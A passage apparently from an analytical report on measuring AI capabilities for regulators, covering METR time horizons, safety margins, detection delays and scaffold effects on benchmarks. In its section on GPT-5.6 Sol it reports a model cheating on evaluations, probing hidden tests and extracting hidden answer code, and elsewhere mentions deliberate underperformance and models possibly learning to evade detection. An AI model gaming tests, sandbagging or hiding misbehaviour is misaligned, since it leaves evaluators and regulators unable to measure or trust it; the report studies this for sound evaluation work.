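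Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for the gains from training it to reason, and the second curve doesn't reach its steepest point until June 2026. They present it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast. Testing it would require reliable measurements of AI models released after that date, which METR's nearly saturated suite could not provide. A finer reanalysis of old AI models would help less, because the competing curves already give similar values for them.

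### Whether equal steps in the score are equal steps in capability

Even perfect measurements and an exactly exponential trend would not show that capability had grown at a constant rate. That conclusion would require an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. A benchmark score can rank models correctly without being an interval scale. For example, going from 40% to 50% may take a small improvement if many tasks are about equally hard, while going from 90% to 95% may take a large one.

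How large an advance looks can depend on the scale. The step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) is larger in hours than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is only a little over one of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. The data don't show which description is right, because they measure how long people take on the tasks, not how much more capable a model has to be to solve them.

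Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so even doublings are not equal steps. They add that there could also be flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, which METR's standard curve would not reveal.

But one of their results supports the coarse view. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), apparently because the flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite. So METR's trend is also close to a straight line in estimated ability. However, this ability scale assumes that the same gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task.

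None of this affects someone who uses the time horizon for what it directly measures. If an employer wants to know the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, hours are the right unit. The objection applies to phrases such as "twice as capable" and to claims that AI progress in general is speeding up.

### Decisions that depend on the level

A constant error doesn't change a trend's slope, but it can reverse a decision about a single model. If a regulator restricts models with horizons above 8 hours, and an evaluation understates every horizon by half, a model with a true horizon of 12 hours will measure 6 and avoid the restriction. The same error would delay the forecast date for crossing 8 hours by only one doubling time, about four months at the rate since 2023, which may be tolerable for planning a new law.

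Horizon levels are especially uncertain at higher success rates. For the most capable AI model then in Moss's data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR reported that another statistical model gave recent 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. These analyses all start from METR's data, so they differ largely because of how they treat uncertain human completion times and the spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length.

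Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and Kwa says METR's suite is useless in these cases. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. A model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so ruling out a lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 passes without a failure. Five bands, each spanning a fourfold range of lengths, would cover 1 minute to 17 hours and need 1,500 tasks, whereas METR's whole suite has 228.

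The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If scoring errors made 2% of them impossible to pass, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

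## The case for bounds and safety margins when the error cannot be modelled

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different time horizons from the same runs of its task suite, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

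| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives a horizon far beyond the suite's reliable range. Dropping the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, and should therefore question the scale.

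METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If we extend the trend since 2023 from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February, a leading model in late June should have a horizon of about 25 hours, which is compatible with the first two intervals in the table.

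Both kinds of evidence have a weakness. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and extrapolating a trend would miss a model that departs from it. METR had also relied on a developer's statements in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

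### Why more runs would not settle it

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The margins of error are about 9, 13 and 9 points. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the three rates stay the same and the margins shrink to about 1 point. The extra 9,900 attempts only confirm that the three rules give different rates, which was already fairly clear from the first 100.

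A capability evaluation is meant to measure how often the model could solve the tasks if it had to do so honestly. Counting cheating as failure instead measures how often it solves them honestly when it can choose its own methods, and counting cheating as success measures how often it gets the checking program to report a pass. In the example, the true rate lies between 30% and 70%, because the model might have solved none of the 40 tasks it cheated on, or all of them. Dropping the cheating attempts gives the right answer only if the model would have solved half of those tasks, as it did with the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the true rate is closer to 30%.

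The evaluator can narrow the range only by changing the protocol, for instance by repairing the faulty tasks and rerunning them. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator without time for this could assign probabilities to the three rules, but the data provide no basis for choosing those probabilities. The evaluator therefore still has to decide which end of the range to act on.

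Later models might make the choice of rule less important. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But this test differs from METR's, and METR had warned in June that a steep fall in bad behaviour might mean models had learned to evade detection.

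### Why a failure proves less than a success

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that fails a test might succeed with better elicitation, and evaluators have no principled way to tell how close their elicitation is to the best possible. Testing the components of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has partly mastered several components might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt.

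They conclude that security measures must guard against at least the capabilities a model has demonstrated, and go further by an amount nobody can state with confidence. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that even this lower bound is conditional, since a pass demonstrates the capability only if the model earned it by permitted means.

Barnett and Thiergart also write that evaluations do not provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. That seems too general, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if it was there. Suppose a regulator sees a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and the testers do not find it. The chance falls to 8% if they would have found the capability 80% of the time, but only to 26% if they would have found it 20% of the time. By the earlier 1-in-11 rule for a regulator who considers a missed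 danger ten times as bad as a false alarm, not finding the capability justifies clearing the model only if the detection rate was above about 77%. The dispute is therefore about whether evaluators can justify claiming a detection rate that high.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Three of the assumptions concern existing models.

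| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by an AI acting autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly justifiable with help from domain experts, but hard for state attackers | Much harder, as a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Possibly justifiable if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
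| Evaluators have elicited the capability adequately | Possibly justifiable if evaluators have access that attackers lack | Unclear how anyone could justify it |

Seven more concern future models. Developers' safety plans typically assume that a weaker "precursor" capability will appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap in computing power between them will be large enough for an evaluator to notice. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify assuming such a gap at present, since both capabilities might arise together from a common cause. They propose that regulation could forbid further development if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. They also say that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous AI, so applying this rule strictly would halt any development that regulators class as high-risk, whatever the model scored.

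### When testers can set an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation in the opposite way, as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the best performance they can, and extrapolates from that to real use. A team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the testers are at least as capable as those people, their result should be an upper bound on what those people could get out of the model.

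Whether this holds depends on labour and skill, which are easier to investigate than the limits of a neural network. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. The contractors can't match everyone who works on openly available models, but they can also read about any better scaffold or fine-tuning method that community publishes, so they stay ahead of the lone attacker.

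The bound applies only while conditions stay the same. If elicitation methods improve, the evaluator has to repeat the test, which helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model or add safeguards. The developer can do neither once the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point, and add that evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training or by fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. METR had a similar advantage with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

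So the two positions are close on misuse and differ mainly over whether today's testers meet the condition. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or elicit too little. The record on safeguards gives this some support, since users have often broken them within hours or days of a release, after the developer's own testers had tried. A small team with a few weeks may be more skilled than any single user and still find less than thousands of users find together. A regulator worried about one unskilled attacker working alone can accept the bound more readily, provided that attacker can't copy what others have found.

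An upper bound on what the model itself might do in real use is harder to obtain. Evaluators instead use a version of the model that they have prompted or fine-tuned to cause as much harm as it can, but Redwood Research lists reasons why this version could do less harm than the model might in real use. Human demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few to train on. They may also teach the wrong approach, since models sometimes do better with strategies no person would use. For example, the AI agents tested on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Models may also underperform deliberately, although METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI system had reviewed the model's reasoning.

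### How large a margin to leave

Redwood Research says imperfect elicitation is tolerable if a safety margin accounts for it. With a margin of m points, the regulator restricts a model once its score reaches c − m instead of the threshold c.

A regulator can choose m without putting a probability on anything. Suppose they know only that the elicitation gap lies between 0 and G points, and set sampling error aside. A score of x then means a capability between x and x + G. If a missed danger costs R times as much per point as a false alarm, clearing the model costs at worst R × (x + G − c), and restricting it costs at worst c − x. The regulator who wants to make the worst outcome as mild as possible restricts the model when the first of these is larger, which gives

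m = G × R / (1 + R)

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the gap is at most 20 points. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the margin is about 18 points and the regulator acts at a score of about 42. If the two errors are equally bad, the margin is 10 points and the regulator acts at 50.

This is a worst-case rule, a kind set aside in the earlier calculation of the value of information. It gives a 20-point gap full weight even if such a gap is very improbable, and it ignores the regulator's prior beliefs. However, the regulator needs only one number instead of a whole distribution. The rule also shows the value of elicitation work to a cautious regulator. If the evaluator can show that the gap is at most 10 points, the margin at a cost ratio of ten falls to 9 points, and models scoring between 42 and 51 no longer face restrictions.

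### A formal model of late detection

Regulators who rely on lower bounds will tend to notice a dangerous capability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, work out how late under simple assumptions. They place danger on a single scale. The true level y_t rises as AI improves, and the evaluator's estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests for levels above y_t always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level, and the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

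P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

This is the chance that every test between y and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate falls short of the truth on average by

(1 − exp(−k × y_t)) / k

which approaches 1/k as models improve. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula, the average estimate minus the truth, makes it negative.) Doubling the sensitivity therefore halves the eventual shortfall.

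In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 each period. The delay in the table is the average number of periods between the true level crossing the threshold and the tests detecting it, counting only the cases in which they detect it. The values of k are those that reproduce the paper's results.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay | Chance of missing the crossing altogether |
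|---|---|---|
| k = 2 throughout | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| k = 0.5 throughout | 1.5 | 8% |
| k = 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| k = 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 | About 40% |

The last row describes evaluators whose tests are mediocre and run out soon after the threshold, much as METR's long tasks do. Its delay looks shorter than the second row's only because so many crossings go undetected and drop out of the average. Tests below level 5 don't affect the chance of missing the crossing, but they let the evaluator see the danger approaching, so Bova and colleagues advise against spending everything at the threshold. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

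The formula also gives the size of a safety margin. If the regulator acts once the estimate reaches m below the threshold, the chance that they have acted by the time the true level reaches the threshold is 1 − exp(−k × m). For this chance to be 95%, m has to be about 3/k. With k = 2, the margin is 1.5 levels. With k = 0.5, it is 6 levels, which is more than the whole distance from zero to the threshold, so tests this weak can't provide 95% assurance. Better tests are worth their cost here because they allow a smaller margin.

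However, the formula assumes that the tests are independent, so that failing the harder ones does not change the chance of passing an easier one. Tests under one protocol can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the protocol prevents every test from detecting the capability. With k = 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is then 27% instead of 8%, and quadrupling the sensitivity only lowers it to 20%.

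Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that r(y) would be hard to infer from any real evaluation. One complication they name is false positives, which an evaluator would record by counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. Their model is more useful for comparing ways of testing than for predicting an actual delay.

### Acting on the upper end of a forecast

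Some evaluation researchers accept that strict guarantees are out of reach but want more than a lower bound. One proposal is to forecast a probability distribution of a model's future capabilities, and to treat the model differently if the distribution's upper 95% bound crosses an agreed threshold. The forecast would draw on measurements of how scores rise with elicitation effort. An evaluator who had spent $1 million on elicitation would predict the results of spending ten or a hundred times as much, allow for better methods in the coming years, and widen the distribution if earlier predictions had been wrong. The curves of score against token budget are a first step toward such measurements, but they cover only one component of elicitation effort.

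The rule implies a ratio between how bad a missed danger is and how bad a false alarm is. Under the rule, the regulator restricts a model once the chance that it is above the line reaches 5%. If each kind of mistake does a fixed amount of harm, this is the right policy for a regulator who considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the harm grows with distance from the line, as in the earlier threshold model, the ratio is about 80 to 1. A regulator who finds this too strict can pick another percentile, but should base it on the harm from each kind of mistake, not on the custom of using 95%.

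The forecast also has to include the elicitation error, or the rule loses most of its safety margin. In the earlier invented case (100 tasks, a threshold of 60 and an elicitation uncertainty of 12 points), the regulator should restrict the model at a corrected score of about 39. If the evaluator applies the same rule but leaves out the elicitation uncertainty, the restriction doesn't begin until the score reaches 52.

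Sampling error matters more under this rule than under a worst-case limit on the gap, because a wide interval is enough to trigger a restriction. Lee reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If the threshold is 40 hours, a regulator who uses the upper end restricts the model even though its estimated horizon was only 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data could do little to limit the upper end, and testing it on longer tasks might have prevented the restriction. This gives developers a reason to pay for better measurement, whereas they benefit from vague results under a rule that requires proof of danger.

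For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the 95% interval also depends on how cheating is counted. It is 40 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and 11,400 hours if METR drops them. The 95% level is meaningful only after someone chooses between these rules.

### How developers have acted without precise results

OpenAI has made at least two major decisions because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defined that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and called the rating a precaution. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest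 in its framework. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

In both cases OpenAI shifted the burden of proof by asking whether its evidence was good enough to place the model below the line, rather than waiting for a score above it. Such a rule doesn't need a precise estimate, but it does need tests good enough to rule the capability out for weaker models, or every model would get the top rating. The Astra statement came 25 days before the designation, which is a rough measure of how much earlier OpenAI acted by not waiting for certainty. OpenAI still began to roll Astra out in the same week as the designation, with restricted access to its strongest cyber capabilities, so a false alarm would have meant losing some uses of the model rather than all of them.

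Anthropic faces a similar question about AI research, because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. If the threshold falls inside that interval, whether it counts as crossed depends on whether the company has to act on the lower end, the middle or the upper end, and a better estimate of the middle may not settle the question.

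Outsiders are in a poor position to judge whether a published interval is wide enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What margins cost

A margin restricts some harmless models, and the burden depends partly on how fast capabilities grow. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in METR's human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. To allow for this, a regulator with a 16-hour threshold has to act at about 7 hours. With horizons doubling every 131 days, leading models reach 7 hours about five months before they reach 16, so restrictions start that much earlier. Covering a further factor of 2 for sampling error lowers the trigger to 3.5 hours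 and brings the restrictions forward by more than nine months in total. Allowing for the worst case of every error quickly makes the margin large, although the errors are unlikely to all point the same way.

Five months may be acceptable to a developer if the restriction is a temporary limit on risky uses of its model, but they are a much heavier burden if it is a halt to development. The formula for the worst-case margin accounts for this difference through R. With a largest gap of 20 points, the margin is 18 points when a missed danger is ten times as bad as the restriction, but only about 7 points when it is half as bad. A regulator can therefore set several triggers for the same danger, with monitoring and restricted access at a low score and a halt only at a much higher one.

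The more serious objection is that setting a margin requires an estimate of the gap, which is the quantity nobody could model. In McFadyen and colleagues' results for Humanity's Last Exam, a margin equal to the average gain from a larger token budget plus two standard deviations is about 33 points, so a regulator with a threshold of 50% would have to act at 17%. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives a margin of about 1 point. A regulator who used either benchmark's margin for the other would be badly wrong. The largest plausible gap is also harder to estimate than the average one, because it depends on rare cases and the study covered only six models.

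Setting a worst-case margin still requires less information than estimating a full distribution, and overestimating the gap errs on the side of caution. But if the largest gap the regulator can justify is so wide that every current model falls inside the margin, no score will lead them to clear a model, and the evaluation has no value for that decision.

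## How much the scaffold changes a score, and whether all models are affected alike

Researchers disagree more about the scaffold than about any other part of the protocol. Some experiments find that changing it moves one model's score by 30 points or more, while others find almost no effect. As with any elicitation error, an effect that is the same for every model can mislead a regulator who uses a fixed threshold, but it doesn't affect a buyer's comparison between models.

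### Main effects and interactions

A scaffold's main effect is how much it raises or lowers scores on average across models. An interaction is the part of its effect that differs from model to model. In the invented example below, the elaborate scaffold adds 15 points on average in both cases.

| Case | Scaffold | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect only | Plain | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
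| Main effect only | Elaborate | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| With an interaction | Plain | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| With an interaction | Elaborate | 65% | 55% | −10 points |

If changing the scaffold changed both models' scores equally (a main effect only), the buyer would pick B under either scaffold. But when A gains 25 points and B gains 5, the ranking reverses. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 20 points. If it were under 10 points, B would still lead, but by less.

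### The GAIA experiment

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, which have to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions in advance and then tested five models with three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans, acts and reviews the answer in three separate roles
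- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times each with every scaffold. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The models' built-in reasoning modes were off. The gap in the next table is the difference in points between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

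| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Starace's headline gap of 28 points for Opus at Level 2 (95% interval 21 to 36) leaves out runs spoiled by an error in Anthropic's interface. The error affected 314 runs, all with Claude models and none with ReAct. If the spoiled runs are counted as failures, as in the table, the gap for Opus is 14 points (7 to 22). The higher figure assumes that Opus would have done as well on the spoiled runs as on the others. If the error occurred mainly on hard questions, the real gap is somewhere between the two.

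Starace predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would depend less on the scaffold than Haiku and Sonnet. A statistical test showed clearly that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction. Without the spoiled runs, the Level 1 gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus shrink as capability rises, from 25 to 13 to 3 points, but at Level 2 they are 26, 22 and 28. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's capability when the task is hard, or that strong models have little room to vary on easy questions. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

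The prediction was more accurate outside the Claude family. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score at Level 2 and the smallest gap between its best and worst scaffolds. Starace counts this gap as borderline evidence of a scaffold effect because its interval excludes zero, but a gap measured this way can never be negative. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, and no two scaffolds had statistically significantly different scores.

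ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The other two scaffolds had the same tools. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant, so this is the experiment's best evidence that the scaffold's effect depends on the model.

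An interaction of this size can change which model a buyer picks. With ReAct, Opus trailed GPT-5.5 by 21 points at Level 2. With Planner-Actor-Rater, it trailed by 8 points if the spoiled runs count as failures and led by 6 if they don't.

### The case for disclosing scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that comparisons of models on long tasks are invalid unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. They also claim that the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar strength.

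One of their main examples is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the software engineering benchmark. It scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Both figures come from a leaderboard that Morph, a software vendor, published in March 2026. On the same leaderboard, the six best models under SEAL scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half the difference between Opus 4.5's two scores.

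Their largest figure, a swing of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It compares SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for coding, with a generalist scaffold on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% with SWE-Agent to 34% with the generalist, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Each lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points under both scaffolds. The lower scores could have badly misled a regulator, but a buyer choosing between these two models would have made the same choice with either scaffold. Only o4-mini was affected differently, losing about 14 points more than the others.

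Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such public results are observational, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets, so they ran a controlled experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per task. Their minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool. The improved scaffold compresses the history and retries failed tools. The full scaffold does both, and also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state.

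| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They report that the variance in scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. The ratio is this large partly because they picked three models within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds to differ in quality.

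They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run in 200. The scaffold's main effect accounts for about 88% of the variance in the nine average scores and the model's for 3%, which leaves less than a tenth for the interaction between them. The rankings changed mainly because the models were almost equally good, so a buyer who picked the wrong one would have lost at most 5 points. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds change scores, but weak evidence that they favour particular models.

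### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of losing them.

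| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, but at equal effort the difference is still at least 36 points. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000, so a larger budget doesn't explain the higher score.

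OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an effect in the same direction.

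The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do when someone gets it to perform well, because OpenAI's customers can turn on the same settings. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparisons between providers, but models tested through the same interface can still have different elicitation gaps. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so a harness that discards it could hurt them more than models trained differently. Results for OpenAI's models alone can't show whether this happens.

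Comparing scores from two different harnesses is worse than using either one for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its earlier coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

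The Provider Adapter also hides most of the difference between effort settings. Astra's scores at the six settings ARC Prize tried are within about 3 points of one another with the Adapter, but span 45 points with the Standard harness.

A scaffold can completely hide differences between models if it does their work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The benchmark's scaffold itself retried requests, cleaned the data and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The scorer was also faulty, giving invented records the same mark as correct ones.

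The researchers then ran seven models on one task, five times each, and compared their submissions with the correct records. With the original scaffold, all seven got full marks. When the models had to make the decisions themselves, four still got full marks, GPT-4o got 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B got zero. The effect of changing the scaffold therefore varied between models as much as the scale allows.

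The same paper's evidence from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, is much weaker. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and reordered the models, but the test used 15 tasks, so a change of 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The researchers note that the noise in a single trial is of the same order as this spread, and none of the scaffold effects was statistically significant.

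### Tests that found little effect

People often ask METR whether its time horizons are too low because it uses its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of commercial coding tools. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, the model considers several possible actions before each step and rates them against one another.

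METR then resampled its results many times, as it does to calculate its intervals. Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex gave the longer horizon in only 14.5%, which if anything favours Triframe, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR checked whether the test was unfair to the commercial tools. It inspected tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected some results where the scorer had rejected right answers because of stray spaces. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the horizon. Some of the tools' failures seem to come from their design for interactive use. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

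The test could still have missed a moderate effect. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon spans about a factor of 2 in each direction. If the errors under the two scaffolds were independent, the test could have missed an improvement of up to about 2.7 times. If the errors had a correlation of 0.73, the same as between different models on METR's tasks, it could have missed one of up to about 1.7 times. On a curve as flat as the one METR fitted to Opus 4.6, these improvements would raise the success rate on tasks near the model's horizon by 8 to 14 percentage points. METR's result is therefore compatible with effects as large as many of those on GAIA.

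In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, a hint that the best scaffold depends on the model. The main test therefore compared each commercial tool with the scaffold that seemed to suit the model better.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found a much smaller role for the scaffold. They ran three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. The tasks ranged from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown substances. They estimated each model's reasoning ability in each domain from separate quiz questions, then used these estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

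The comparison covered only two standard scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that better scaffolds alone can't fix the models' reasoning. But they also tested much stronger help by giving a model the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On a machine-learning task with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps were enough to improve results. On tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from spectra, the model improved only after seeing nearly the whole solution, which suggests that a scaffold can't easily supply an ability the model lacks.

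### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Ríos-García and colleagues partly because their experiments were designed differently. Zhang and colleagues compared very similar models in deliberately different scaffolds, while Ríos-García and colleagues compared very different models, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), in two simple scaffolds. The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are in the experiment. Adding one weak model to Zhang and colleagues' experiment would raise the model's share without changing what any scaffold does.

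Other comparisons fall between these extremes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds and by 16.8 points across twelve models. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

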